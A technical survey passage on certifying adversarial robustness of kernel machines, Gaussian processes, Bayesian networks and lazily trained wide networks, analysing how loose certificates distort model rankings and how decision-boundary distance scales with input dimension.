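The 100x − 99x example used hand-picked coefficients, but KRR can produce the same effect. With the linear kernel and training points at −2, −1, 1 and 2, each labelled with its sign, KRR fits g(x) = wx with w = 6/(10 + λ). Since w is positive for every λ, the classifier is always the sign of x. It labels every training point correctly, and its true radius at x = 1 is 1.

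The coefficients change with λ. They are (4 + λ)/(λ(10 + λ)) for the point at 1 and (λ − 2)/(λ(10 + λ)) for the point at 2, and the points at −1 and −2 have the same coefficients with opposite signs. Bounding the four terms separately gives a certified radius of 3λ/(8 − λ) for λ < 2 and 1 for λ ≥ 2.

| λ | Coefficient at 1 | Coefficient at 2 | Certified radius at x = 1 | True radius at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
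| 0.01 | 40.1 | −19.9 | 0.0038 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.06 | −1.88 | 0.038 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.455 | −0.091 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.0089 | 1 | 1 |

Raising λ from 0.01 to 10 multiplies the certified radius by 266, entirely because the certificate becomes tighter. A straight line through the origin cannot fit labels of 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2. When λ is small, the fitted line overshoots the label at x = 2, which makes that point's coefficient negative. Once λ exceeds 2, the line no longer overshoots, so the terms at x = 1 stop cancelling and the certificate becomes exact.

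The linear kernel's coefficients grow without limit as λ goes to 0 because its kernel matrix is singular. The NTK matrix of distinct images is normally invertible, so its coefficients stay finite. This fits the top of Chen and colleagues' table, where the radius hardly changes between λ = 0 and λ = 0.001.

### Reading the NTK results in terms of cancellation

The interval certificate's approximate radius depends on the fit only through the ratio of the output |g(x₀)| to the total size of its terms, Σᵢ |αᵢ| Θ(x₀, xᵢ). The true ℓ∞ radius is, to first order, |g(x₀)|/‖∇g(x₀)‖₁. Terms can cancel in this gradient, but not in the certificate's sum of absolute values.

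The formula gives an estimate of how much cancellation each row of the table implies. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the formula's other main factor, ‖x₀‖/√d, is about 0.3 for a typical image. For the interpolant, a certified radius of 0.000033 means the terms add up to more than 2,000 times the output. The ratio is about 3 for KRR with λ = 1000 and about 10 for the SVM. These figures are rough because the formula is approximate and the radii are averages.

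The certified radius also levels off at the bottom of the KRR rows, rising by only 28% between λ = 100 and λ = 1000. The coefficients should be close to their limit by then. The eigenvalues of **K** add up to the sum of ‖xᵢ‖²/d over the 12,665 training images, which is about 1,300 on the same pixel scale. In Chen and colleagues' convention, λ = 1000 adds 500 to each eigenvalue, and at most two eigenvalues can be larger than 500. The contributions of the two classes still partly cancel in the limit, because every training image has a positive kernel value with every test image.

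The SVM's large radius has a similar explanation. The hinge loss does not penalise an output beyond the label, so an SVM coefficient never has the opposite sign to its label, for any λ. The SVM therefore avoids the cancellation within classes that affects KRR at small λ. This could account for much of its 244-fold advantage over the interpolant.

Another problem with comparing the SVM and KRR at a similar λ is that λ caps the SVM's coefficients but not KRR's. The ranking also depends on the λ chosen for KRR. The SVM's certified radius is eight times that of KRR with λ = 1, which has the same accuracy as the SVM, but less than half that of KRR with λ = 100.

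### Reasons to expect a real gain

There are several reasons to think regularisation increases the true radii, although by an unknown amount, and none of this shows that it leaves them unchanged.

One comes from the geometry of feature space. The signed distance from the training point Φ(xᵢ) to the decision boundary is yᵢg(xᵢ)/‖β‖, and its average over the n training points is

⟨β, s⟩/(n‖β‖), where s = Σᵢ yᵢ Φ(xᵢ).

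By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is largest when β points in the direction of s, the direction KRR approaches as λ grows. The same inequality also shows that the average never falls as λ increases. Stronger regularisation therefore moves the boundary further from the training points, on average, in feature space.

This result does not depend on how one writes g as a sum, so cancellation cannot explain it. However, it concerns training images, while the table covers test images. In addition, an attacker perturbs the input rather than its features, and for the ReLU NTK the distance between features poorly predicts the distance between inputs.

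Ranking by average radius also favours KRR with a very large λ, because it maximises the mean distance to the boundary over the training set. A hard-margin SVM instead maximises the smallest distance. Which model is more robust depends on whether one cares about the images closest to the boundary or the typical ones.

Attacks on kernel models provide some more direct evidence. Tsilivis and Kempe split the NTK interpolant into a sum of features, one for each eigenvector of **K**, and attacked each feature separately on held-out images from MNIST and from the car and aeroplane classes of CIFAR-10. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be the most robust. Many with smaller eigenvalues were useful for classification but easy to attack. KRR multiplies the feature with eigenvalue μ by μ/(μ + λ), so a larger λ gives relatively more weight to the robust features. However, Tsilivis and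 Kempe could not get a classifier that was both accurate and robust by keeping only those features.

The interpolant also does badly in theory. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that its adversarial risk diverges in regression, while early stopping avoids this. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* states that a smaller C (stronger regularization) makes SVMs more robust to adversarial perturbations by encouraging larger margins. However, its certificates cover flipped labels rather than perturbed inputs.

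KRR with a large λ therefore probably has larger true radii than the interpolant on this task. This conclusion does not extend to the factor of 790, and there is much less reason to trust the SVM's position in the ranking.

### What a sound comparison needs

Ranking models by certified radius mainly requires an upper bound on each model's robustness alongside the certified lower bound. Suppose a certificate proves that model A's prediction at some input is safe up to a radius of 0.02, and an attack changes model B's prediction at the same input with a perturbation of size 0.01. Then A is more robust than B at that input, even if the certificate is loose and the attack is weak. If A's certified radius is smaller than B's attack distance, these two bounds don't establish whether A is more robust than B.

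This gives a simple test for Chen and colleagues' main claim. To show that KRR with λ = 1000 is more robust than the interpolant, attacks on the interpolant would have to succeed with perturbations smaller than the regularised model's certified radii, which average 0.026, or about 7 grey levels. To show the same for the SVM, the attacks would have to succeed below about 0.008. If they succeeded on most test images, they would prove the ranking for those images, however loose the certificates are.

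Such attacks are cheap for kernel machines. Tsilivis and Kempe derive a one-step ℓ∞ attack on NTK regression,

x̃ = x − yε · sign(∇g(x)), with ∇g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇Θ(x, xᵢ).

A one-step gradient attack requires the model's coefficients, which the certificate already uses, and the gradient of the kernel, which has a closed form for the two-layer ReLU NTK. Increasing ε until the prediction changes gives an upper bound on the true radius, and taking repeated smaller steps, as PGD does, would usually tighten this bound. Tsilivis and Kempe report accuracy under attacks of a fixed size, so their results cannot be compared directly with certified radii.

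A sound comparison needs both certified radii and attack distances. Both have thus been available since 2022, but no published study appears to report them for the same NTK models under perturbations of the test input.

In the closest precedent, Hein and Andriushchenko's work on Gaussian kernels, the classifier with the largest average certified radius also had the smallest average attack distance. Every certified average was far below every attack average, so even the two measures together do not show which classifier was the most robust.

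Equal accuracy matters because a classifier that returns the same class for every input has an infinite true radius everywhere. Among the models in the table with a single test error, KRR's largest gain is 30-fold, at λ = 1. The fit with the 790-fold gain makes five errors, which is still very few, but it is a different classifier, and part of any real gain in its radii may have come from giving up accuracy.

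Ranking models also requires using the same norm and verifier for all of them, as Chen and colleagues did. That isn't sufficient, however, since the four-point example also used the same verifier in every row. Adding a second verifier that responds differently to cancellation is a useful check. One candidate is the feature-space radius |g(x)|/‖β‖, which is the same for 100x − 99x and for x. It gives only small input radii for the ReLU NTK, but if two certificates with different weaknesses gave different rankings, that would show that tightness was affecting at least one of them.

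Averages can mislead even when every radius is exact. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show this for smoothed classifiers, where researchers commonly rank training methods by the mean certified radius. They compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The other gives the correct class on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. Which has the larger average depends on how many noisy copies one uses to estimate the probabilities:

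| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier correct on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier stays ahead for any number of copies above 200. The average is also sensitive to improvements on inputs that were already easy. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to an input's radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods had raised the average but made the classifier worse on hard inputs. They reached the highest average so far on CIFAR-10, partly by discarding hard inputs during training. They recommend reporting the full distribution of these probabilities across inputs.

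Only smoothing depends on noisy copies, but the reasons for reporting distributions apply equally to kernel certificates. Chen and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.0026 for the SVM's radii and none for KRR. A larger mean radius at λ = 1000 could reflect a gain on nearly all images, or a large gain on one class and a loss on the other. The second is realistic because in the large-λ limit each training image contributes in proportion to its length. Zeros usually have more ink than ones, so they have more influence on every prediction. Plotting each image's certified radius and attack distance, separately for the two digits, would show whether this happens.

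Finally, zeros and ones are among the easiest pairs of digits to separate, and every model in the table has almost perfect accuracy, so the task can't show how much accuracy one has to give up for larger radii. A classifier that compares total similarities may work for zeros and ones but fail on similar digits, such as 4 and 9, or on natural images. On those tasks, the best λ for accuracy could be much smaller than the one that maximises the certified radius, and the ranking of the models could change.

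## Guarantees for Gaussian processes and infinitely wide Bayesian networks

Each certificate described so far covers one fixed function. A Gaussian process posterior is a distribution over functions, with a mean and a variance at every input. If only the last layer of a very wide network is trained, the resulting network is a random draw from the NNGP posterior. A certificate for the posterior mean covers the average of many such networks. Without examining the weights of a single trained network, one can only give the probability that it is robust.

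### Probabilistic safety

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, gave this probability a definition and an upper bound. Let f be a function drawn from the posterior, x₀ a test input and T a box of inputs containing x₀. They define

φ = P( f(x₀) − f(x) > δ for some x in T ),

and call the output safe with probability 1 − ε if φ is at most ε. For the output of the correct class, φ is the probability that an attacker who knows the sampled function can lower that output by more than δ. They also bound a stricter quantity, which counts changes in both directions and adds them up over all outputs.

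Checking the inputs one at a time would miss most of the risk. In Cardelli and colleagues' example, ten inputs have independent outputs, each safe with probability 0.85, so the probability that all ten are safe is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. If the outputs were perfectly correlated, that probability would be 0.85. A Gaussian process usually gives nearby inputs strongly correlated outputs, so the joint probability depends on how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

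The example also shows the difference between guarantees for a sampled function and guarantees for an average. Suppose the posterior mean is 1.04 and the standard deviation is 1 at all ten inputs, so each output is positive with probability 0.85. A certificate for the posterior mean succeeds because the mean is the same at every input. A certificate for the averaged prediction (the class probability averaged over the posterior) also succeeds, because this probability depends only on the mean and variance at each input. But about 80% of the sampled functions are negative at one or more of the ten inputs.

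If more than half of the sampled functions are positive throughout T, then the median output is positive at every input in T. The median of a Gaussian equals its mean, so the posterior mean is also positive throughout T.

### Bounding the largest drop

The set T contains infinitely many inputs, so one can't multiply probabilities as in the example. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the largest drop directly. Let Z(x) = f(x₀) − f(x). The values of f are jointly Gaussian, so Z is also a Gaussian process. Its mean is μ(x₀) − μ(x), where μ is the posterior mean. The quantity φ is the probability that the supremum of Z over T exceeds δ.

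First, separate the mean from the randomness. Let M be the largest drop in the posterior mean over T, and let Ẑ be Z with its mean subtracted. The supremum of Z is at most M plus the supremum of Ẑ, so

φ ≤ P( sup Ẑ > δ − M ).

The Borell-TIS inequality then limits how far the supremum can rise above its expected value E. If v is the largest variance of Ẑ(x) over T, then for any u > E,

P( sup Ẑ > u ) ≤ exp( −(u − E)²/(2v) ).

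The supremum of infinitely many Gaussian variables therefore has a tail no heavier than this bound, and the largest single variance is the only variance that appears in it. The correlation between inputs affects the bound through E.

Dudley's entropy integral bounds E. Let τ(x, x′) be the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′), which works as a distance between inputs. Inputs with a small τ between them have almost the same random output, so E depends on how many clearly different inputs T contains. Let N(z) be the number of balls of radius z, measured by τ, needed to cover T, and let Δ be the largest τ between any two inputs in T. Then

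E ≤ 12 ∫₀^{Δ/2} √(ln N(z)) dz.

To bound N(z), suppose that T is a cube with sides of length s in k dimensions and that τ(x, x′) ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Covering T with small cubes gives N(z) ≤ (1 + √k·L·s/z)ᵏ. Write I for the resulting bound on E and let η = δ − M − I. If η is positive, the theorem gives

φ ≤ exp( −η²/(2v) ).

(The printed appendix omits the minus sign from the Borell-TIS inequality. It also bounds Δ by 2v, while its own triangle-inequality argument gives 2√v. For variances below 1, using 2v can make the integral too small and the guarantee invalid.)

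Dudley's term usually determines whether the theorem gives a useful bound. The Euclidean diameter of the cube is √k·s, so √k·L·s is at least Δ, and evaluating the integral gives I ≥ 8.1√k·Δ. With one perturbed pixel, Δ = √v = 0.01 and M = 0.05, I is at least 0.081. If I equals this minimum, the theorem bounds φ by about 0.17 at δ = 0.15 and by less than one in a billion at δ = 0.2, but gives no bound at δ = 0.13. With 25 perturbed pixels and the same Δ, δ would have to exceed 0.45 for the theorem to give any bound.

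The constant in Cardelli and colleagues' bounds seems far from tight, although they describe the bounds as tight. For a random linear function f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with independent standard normal weights and x₀ at the centre of the cube, the expected supremum is 0.4√k·Δ. The √k growth is therefore real, but the constant is about 20 times too large.

They checked the theorem on a regression problem with two inputs, drawing 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluating each at 2,025 points around a test input. The theoretical bounds were closer to the sampled estimates where the posterior variance was low. Sampling can only underestimate φ, because a function may drop between grid points. The same two inequalities also give guarantees for untrained random networks.

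### From the ReLU kernel to the posterior

The theorem needs upper bounds on M, v, Δ and L. For a network with one hidden layer, no bias and inputs scaled to length 1, the NNGP kernel is proportional to

κ(u) = √(1 − u²) + u(π − arccos u), with u = ⟨x, xᵢ⟩.

The slope of κ is π − arccos u, which stays between 0 and π and increases with u, so κ is convex. Over any range of u, it therefore lies below the chord joining its endpoints and above any of its tangents. Since u is linear in x, these lines bound each kernel value between two linear functions of the input.

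The posterior mean is a kernel sum, μ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ). Cardelli and colleagues bound it from below by using the lower line where αᵢ is positive and the upper line where αᵢ is negative. These lines add up to a single linear function of x, whose minimum over a box has a closed form. Subtracting that minimum from μ(x₀) gives a bound on M. Because the method adds the lines before minimising, coefficients of opposite sign can cancel, as they do with SAVer's affine forms. Chen and colleagues' interval certificate loses this cancellation because it minimises each term separately.

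To find v, let r be the vector of kernel values between x and the training points, and r₀ the same vector for x₀. The variance of f(x₀) − f(x) is its prior variance minus (r − r₀)ᵀ**K**⁻¹(r − r₀), the reduction due to the training data. Bounding the variance from above therefore requires minimising this reduction, which is a convex quadratic function of r, but r depends non-linearly on x. Replacing that dependence with the pairs of lines gives a convex quadratic programme, which a standard solver can handle. The triangle inequality then gives Δ ≤ 2√v. L can be computed from the prior alone, because conditioning on data never increases the variance of a difference.

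The formula for κ holds only for inputs of length 1, but changing pixels within a box generally changes the length of the image. Rescaling the image back to length 1 makes u a non-linear function of the pixels. Cardelli and colleagues don't discuss this, and a complete proof would also need bounds on ‖x‖, like those in Chen and colleagues' certificate.

The argument also extends to wide networks in which every layer trains. The trained output f∞ is a linear function of the random initial output f₀, so it is still a Gaussian process. If f₀ has mean zero, the mean of f∞ is the NTK interpolant. Theorem 1 also applies to this process, but using it would require deriving new values for its constants. Bounding the mean would be harder, because straight lines approximate the NTK poorly near its kink.

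### The MNIST study

Cardelli and colleagues applied the theorem to Gaussian processes with the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network. They trained on between 100 and 2,000 MNIST images and treated classification as least-squares regression. Test accuracy rose from 77% to 95% as the training set grew. Their main model was trained on 1,000 images and used the kernel of a network with two hidden layers.

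They used SIFT, a standard image-processing method, to pick out salient patches, which they call features, and each test changed only the pixels in one patch. They examined 14 patches from three test images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.05 or 0.15. Most of the 14 bounds on φ were similar at 0.05. At 0.15, some had almost doubled while others had hardly changed, and two patches in the first image had swapped places in the ranking. Patches that SIFT rated as more prominent were not consistently more or less robust. These are comparisons of upper bounds, so some of the differences between patches could be due to how tight the bounds are. Checking the bounds by sampling was infeasible with so many pixels.

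In a second experiment, Cardelli and colleagues examined a common defence, which rejects inputs whose predictions are too uncertain. The defence works best if adversarial inputs have much higher posterior variance than ordinary ones. For one patch in each of the three images, they computed the highest variance that a perturbation of up to 0.15 per pixel could produce, divided by the variance at the original image. This ratio rose steadily with the number of training images. It fell rapidly as they increased the depth of the corresponding network from one layer to ten, and then levelled off. They concluded that more data may help detect adversarial inputs, while more complex architectures can undermine the defence.

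The measurement only partly supports that conclusion. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the labels, so the model may classify the highest-variance input correctly. An attacker would look for a misclassified input with low variance, and the paper cites earlier attacks that found such inputs. The less robust patches also had higher variance ratios, but this is partly true by construction, since a larger variance raises the bound on φ.

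### Branch and bound

Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, bounded the averaged prediction instead. Their method gives a range of class probabilities that is guaranteed for the fitted model, rather than a probability of being safe.

A two-class Gaussian process classifier has a hidden function f and a curve σ that turns its value into a probability between 0 and 1. The posterior of f is not exactly Gaussian, so the classifier uses a Gaussian approximation with mean μ(x) and variance V(x). A common choice of curve is σ(f) = Φ(λf), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The averaged probability of the first class is then

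π(x) = Φ( μ(x)/√(λ⁻² + V(x)) ).

A lower bound on π over a box combines the lowest possible mean with the least favourable variance. Higher variance pulls π towards one half, so this is the largest variance if the lowest mean is positive and the smallest if it is negative. For example, if λ = 1, the mean lies between 0.5 and 1, and the variance lies between 0.2 and 1, then π lies between 0.64 and 0.82. The true range may be narrower, since the lowest mean and the highest variance may occur at different inputs.

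Branch and bound removes this slack by dividing the box. To find the minimum of π, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Take the region with the smallest lower bound and recompute its bounds on the mean, the variance and π.
2. Evaluate π at an input in the region, which gives an upper bound on the minimum.
3. If the two bounds differ by more than a chosen error ε, split the region in two.

The smallest lower bound among the remaining regions is always valid for the whole box, so a user can stop the algorithm at any time and still have a guarantee. As the regions shrink, the linear bounds on the kernel converge to its true values. Blaas and colleagues proved that the algorithm therefore reaches any tolerance ε > 0 in a finite number of steps. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) extended the method to regression and a wider class of kernels in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian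 Processes*.

For regression, a Gaussian process predicts with its posterior mean, which is a kernel ridge regression (KRR) model with λ equal to the noise variance. Branch and bound can therefore find the range of a kernel machine's output over a box to any precision, and repeating this for different box sizes would determine its true ℓ∞ radius. A ranking of kernel models by these radii would not depend on how tight each certificate is.

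The mean also determines the label when there are two classes. If the curve is Φ or the logistic function, π exceeds one half exactly when μ is positive, so the variance affects only the confidence. With three or more classes, the variance can also change the label.

### Experiments with branch and bound

Blaas and colleagues used Gaussian kernels rather than the kernel of an infinitely wide network. They tested on a two-dimensional synthetic problem, a spam-detection dataset, and MNIST images of threes and eights. They first enlarged the perturbation box around each of four test inputs until it contained an adversarial example, with ε = 0.02. They perturbed only ten pixels in one of the two MNIST images and three in the other.

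They found adversarial examples for all four inputs. A gradient attack designed for Gaussian process classifiers succeeded only on the spam example and failed on the MNIST images even when the selected pixels could take any value. At the synthetic test point, the gradient points away from the decision boundary, so the attack moves in the wrong direction however large the box is.

They then measured the width of the probability range, π_max − π_min, for 50 random test inputs from each dataset. They compared two approximations of the posterior. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the posterior's peak, while Expectation Propagation fits the Gaussian's mean and variance to the posterior as a whole. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower and more accurate sampling method, as a reference.

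| Dataset | Laplace: distance from reference | Expectation Propagation: distance from reference | Robustness of Expectation Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 | About 5 times that of Laplace |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 | Smallest advantage of the three |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 | About 5 times that of Laplace |

Blaas and colleagues infer that a more accurate posterior makes a classifier more robust. Unlike in the comparisons of certified radii for the NTK, loose bounds can't explain the difference if the algorithm runs until it converges. But results from three datasets can only suggest a relationship. A narrow probability range also doesn't imply a distant decision boundary, since a classifier that gives every input a probability of 0.5 has a range of zero.

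### The cost of an exact answer

Bounding the variance is much harder than bounding the mean, which takes one pass over the training points. With N training points and d input dimensions, Patanè and colleagues' upper bound on the variance requires solving a quadratic programme with d + 2N + Nd variables, which takes time cubic in the number of variables. For the 1,000 training images of 14 × 14 pixels they used, that is about 198,000 variables. Finding the exact lower bound is NP-hard, so they use a looser one that requires solving 2N + 1 linear programmes.

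The algorithm repeats this work for every region, and in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of perturbed dimensions. Splitting each dimension once produces 1,024 regions for ten pixels and about 10²³⁶ for a full 784-pixel image. The MNIST experiments therefore perturb only a few pixels or a patch, and a guarantee for one patch doesn't cover changes elsewhere in the image.

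Adding classes also requires much more computation. The multi-class method divides the space of hidden outputs into a grid with on the order of 1/εᵐ cells for m classes. At ε = 0.02, that is about 125,000 cells for three classes and 10¹⁷ for ten.

### Finite Bayesian networks

A finite Bayesian network has a distribution over its weights, and the resulting distribution over functions generally has no closed form. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane et al., 2023) therefore works with the weights to bound both the probability that a sampled network is robust and the averaged prediction.

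To bound the probability of robustness, the method samples a weight vector from the posterior, puts a small box around it, and passes the input box and the weight box through the network together, using interval bound propagation (IBP) or tighter linear bounds. If every possible output is safe, every network in the weight box is robust. The total posterior probability of non-overlapping safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of robustness. To bound the averaged prediction, the method weights the worst output in each box by the box's posterior probability and assumes the worst possible output for all weights outside the boxes.

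These bounds hold with certainty, but they may not converge to the true values as the number of boxes grows, because passing boxes through the network still introduces error. Covering the posterior is also difficult. A box that extends 2.5 standard deviations in each direction contains at most 98.8% of the distribution of one weight, but at most about four millionths of the posterior over 1,000 independent Gaussian weights.

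This makes one of the paper's main results hard to interpret. Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million boxes and certified 74% of them as safe with probability above 0.98. They used five weight boxes of that width for networks with 125 hidden units and more than 1,000 weights. Under a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, five such boxes contain far too little probability to reach 0.98. The method as described could reach 0.98 only if the posterior were a finite list of sampled weight vectors, which the paper also allows.

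Wicker and colleagues also cite a proof that infinitely wide Bayesian networks resist gradient-based attacks, given unlimited data and perfect training. Such a result doesn't rule out adversarial examples, as Blaas and colleagues' synthetic test point illustrates.

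## How close the decision boundary lies in wide networks

The certificates described so far are computed for one fitted model or one posterior. Other theorems predict robustness from the architecture and training regime, without using fitted coefficients. Most describe how the distance to the decision boundary, as a fraction of the input's Euclidean norm, scales with the input dimension d. The fraction 1/√d comes up repeatedly. For a 784-pixel image it is 3.6%, which for a typical MNIST digit means changing every pixel by about three grey levels.

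### A lower bound for random networks

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) gives a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary for untrained networks with random Gaussian weights and biases. The result covers almost any combination of fully connected layers, convolutions, skip connections and pooling in the limit of infinite width, where the network is a Gaussian process with mean zero and the NNGP kernel.

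The theorem requires two properties of the kernel. The output's standard deviation at x must be at least C‖x‖, and the feature vectors of two inputs x and y must be at most MC‖x − y‖ apart, for some constants C and M. Let x₀ be the input and q any failure probability between 0 and 1. Then the following hold, each with probability at least 1 − q over the random weights:

- The output has no zero within an ℓ1 distance of q√π‖x₀‖ / (M(12√(ln 4d) + 8 ln d √(ln 2d) + 2√π)).
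- Along any one direction fixed before drawing the weights, the output has no zero within a distance of πq‖x₀‖/(2M + π).

The lengths ‖x₀‖ are Euclidean. For ReLU networks, M is the square root of the number of input pixels divided by the number of pixels just before the final flattening. It is 1 without pooling and 4 if pooling reduces a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8. M doesn't depend on the variances of the weights and biases. The ReLU NTK fails the second condition because the distance between its features for two nearby inputs scales with the square root of the distance between the inputs, so the theorem doesn't extend to a Gaussian process with that covariance.

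The ℓ1 norm suits the proof because a random function changes little over an ℓ1 ball. If f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with standard normal weights, a perturbation of ℓ1 size r changes the output by at most r times the largest |wⱼ|, which grows only as √(2 ln d). A perturbation of ℓ2 size r can change it by r‖w‖, or about r√d. Since an ℓ2 ball of radius r/√d fits inside the ℓ1 ball of radius r, the theorem also gives an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x₀‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. If the entries of x₀ have similar sizes, the relative distance is of order 1/√d in every ℓp norm.

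To prove the first statement, De Palma and colleagues condition on the output at x₀. Elsewhere in the ball, the conditional mean keeps at least a fraction 1 − Mr/‖x₀‖ of that output. The remainder is a random process with mean zero, and Dudley's integral and the Borell-TIS inequality limit its supremum to order MCr, times logarithms. The sign can therefore change only if the output at x₀ is already that small, meaning that x₀ is near the boundary. The output at x₀ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at least C‖x₀‖, so the failure probability is of order Mr/‖x₀‖, times the same logarithms.

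For the second statement, they rescale the process along the line to constant variance and apply Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a smooth one-dimensional Gaussian process. The expected number here is at most 2Mr/(π(‖x₀‖ − r)), so the probability of at least one zero is also at most this value.

The random linear function satisfies both conditions with M = 1, and its distances are easy to calculate, so it is useful for checking the constants. For d = 784 and q = 0.1, the distances as fractions of ‖x₀‖ are as follows.

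| Set of perturbations | Guaranteed by the theorem | Random linear function |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction, orthogonal to x₀ | 0.061 | 0.32 |
| ℓ1 ball | 0.00097 | 0.037 |
| ℓ2 ball | 0.000035 | 0.0045 |

The bound for a fixed direction is reasonably good. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds are too small by factors of about 40 and 130, and De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are not sharp. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the distances scale. Noise in a direction chosen independently of the network can reach a fixed fraction of the image's length before it changes the label, while an attacker may need only a fraction of order 1/√d.

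De Palma and colleagues cite several papers from 2018 and 2019 that use high-dimensional geometry to derive an upper bound of the same order on the perturbation an attacker needs. On some data distributions, if a classifier's error rate stays above zero as the input dimension d grows, a perturbation of relative size O(1/√d) can change the label of a correctly classified input. These results depend on the shape of the data distribution and apply to any classifier, wide or narrow.

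### Random and trained networks under attack

De Palma and colleagues tested the scaling on several architectures, including a small residual network. For each input size they drew 200 random networks, attacked each at ten random images with several methods, and kept the smallest successful perturbation. The median ℓ1 distance grew as √d, the median ℓ2 distance stayed constant, and the median ℓ∞ distance shrank as 1/√d, as the theory predicts for images whose ℓ2 norm grows as √d. The results agreed well with the theory from about 100 input dimensions. Together with the theorem's lower bound, these attacks make 1/√d a credible estimate of the true order.

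They also trained the residual network on two binary tasks, telling odd from even MNIST digits and separating two arbitrary groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. On MNIST, training hardly changed the median attack distance for training and test images, but reduced it for random images. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the distance by a factor of about three. They suggest that MNIST's uniform backgrounds make it easier to place images far from the boundary, and that the CIFAR-10 networks, which reached 99% training and 83% test accuracy, may rely on noise-like signals.

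The theorem doesn't cover these trained networks. De Palma and colleagues extend it to networks trained by Bayesian inference, assuming that a random network of the same architecture generated the labels. A sample from the posterior then has the same distribution as a random network, when averaged over all the labels that could have occurred. This is little help with real labels, because the average includes every labelling that a random network might produce, and few of those resemble "odd or even". De Palma and colleagues conjecture that a guarantee for gradient descent would need the labels to look typical of the initial random network.

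### One gradient step after lazy training

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves an upper bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary for trained networks whose weights stay close to their random initialization. It extends earlier work showing that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples for wide random ReLU networks.

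Their network has two layers and inputs of length 1,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ max(0, wₛ·x).

The output weights aₛ are random signs that training leaves fixed, and the hidden weights wₛ start as standard normal vectors. The lazy regime is the set of networks in which every wₛ lies within C₀/√m of its starting value, for a constant C₀. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for any fixed input x and with high probability over the initial weights, a step of length C₂/‖∇f(x)‖ along the gradient, where C₂ is another constant, flips the sign of f for every network in this set. Since ‖∇f(x)‖ is at least √d/4, this length is at most 4C₂/√d.

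The proof compares three quantities:

1. **The output is of order 1.** At initialisation it is a sum of m random terms divided by √m, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. Training can move each term by at most C₀/m, so it can change the output by at most C₀.
2. **The gradient is of order √d.** It is the sum of the active neurons' signed weight vectors, divided by √m. Each of its d coordinates has variance ½, so its length is about 0.71√d, or 20 for 784 pixels. Lazy training moves the weight vectors too little to remove it, and switches only about √m of the m neurons on or off at a given input.
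3. **The gradient changes by much less than √d over the step.** The function is therefore almost linear along the step, which lowers the output by nearly C₂. Choosing C₂ larger than the output flips the sign.

The network is vulnerable because its initial random function persists through training. Fitting the labels only requires changing the output by an amount of order 1, and a lazily trained network does this without removing the much larger random gradient.

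The theorem holds for any training algorithm, including adversarial training, as long as the weights stay in the lazy set. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, Wang and colleagues deduce that attacks of size 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, raise the error of every network in the set to at least 90%. They note that this may contradict the assumption, in a 2019 convergence proof for adversarial training by Gao and colleagues, that a robust network exists near the initial weights.

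The theorem requires the network's width to lie between d^2.4 and C₄ exp(d^0.24), where d is the input dimension and C₄ is a constant whose value Wang and colleagues do not give. For 784 pixels, the lower limit is about nine million neurons, while exp(d^0.24) is only about 140. If C₄ = 1, a width can satisfy both limits only above about three million input dimensions. Because of the upper limit, the theorem doesn't cover the limit of infinite width at a fixed dimension.

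Second, C₀ has to stay fixed as d grows. If C₀ is comparable to √d, training can raise the output by an amount comparable to the random gradient's length, or cancel a comparable part of that gradient. The argument then no longer guarantees a small attack.

### What the lazy-training experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST zeros and ones, shrinking the images to vary the dimension d from 25 to 784. They trained networks of 1,000 to 100,000 neurons and stopped training if any neuron left the lazy set, with C₀ between 10 and 40. All the networks had less than 1% test error. The gradient grew roughly as √d, and the smallest successful one-step perturbation shrank roughly as 1/√d. The required perturbation increased with C₀. At 784 pixels, these widths are far below the theorem's lower limit, so the scaling seems to hold at widths the proof doesn't cover.

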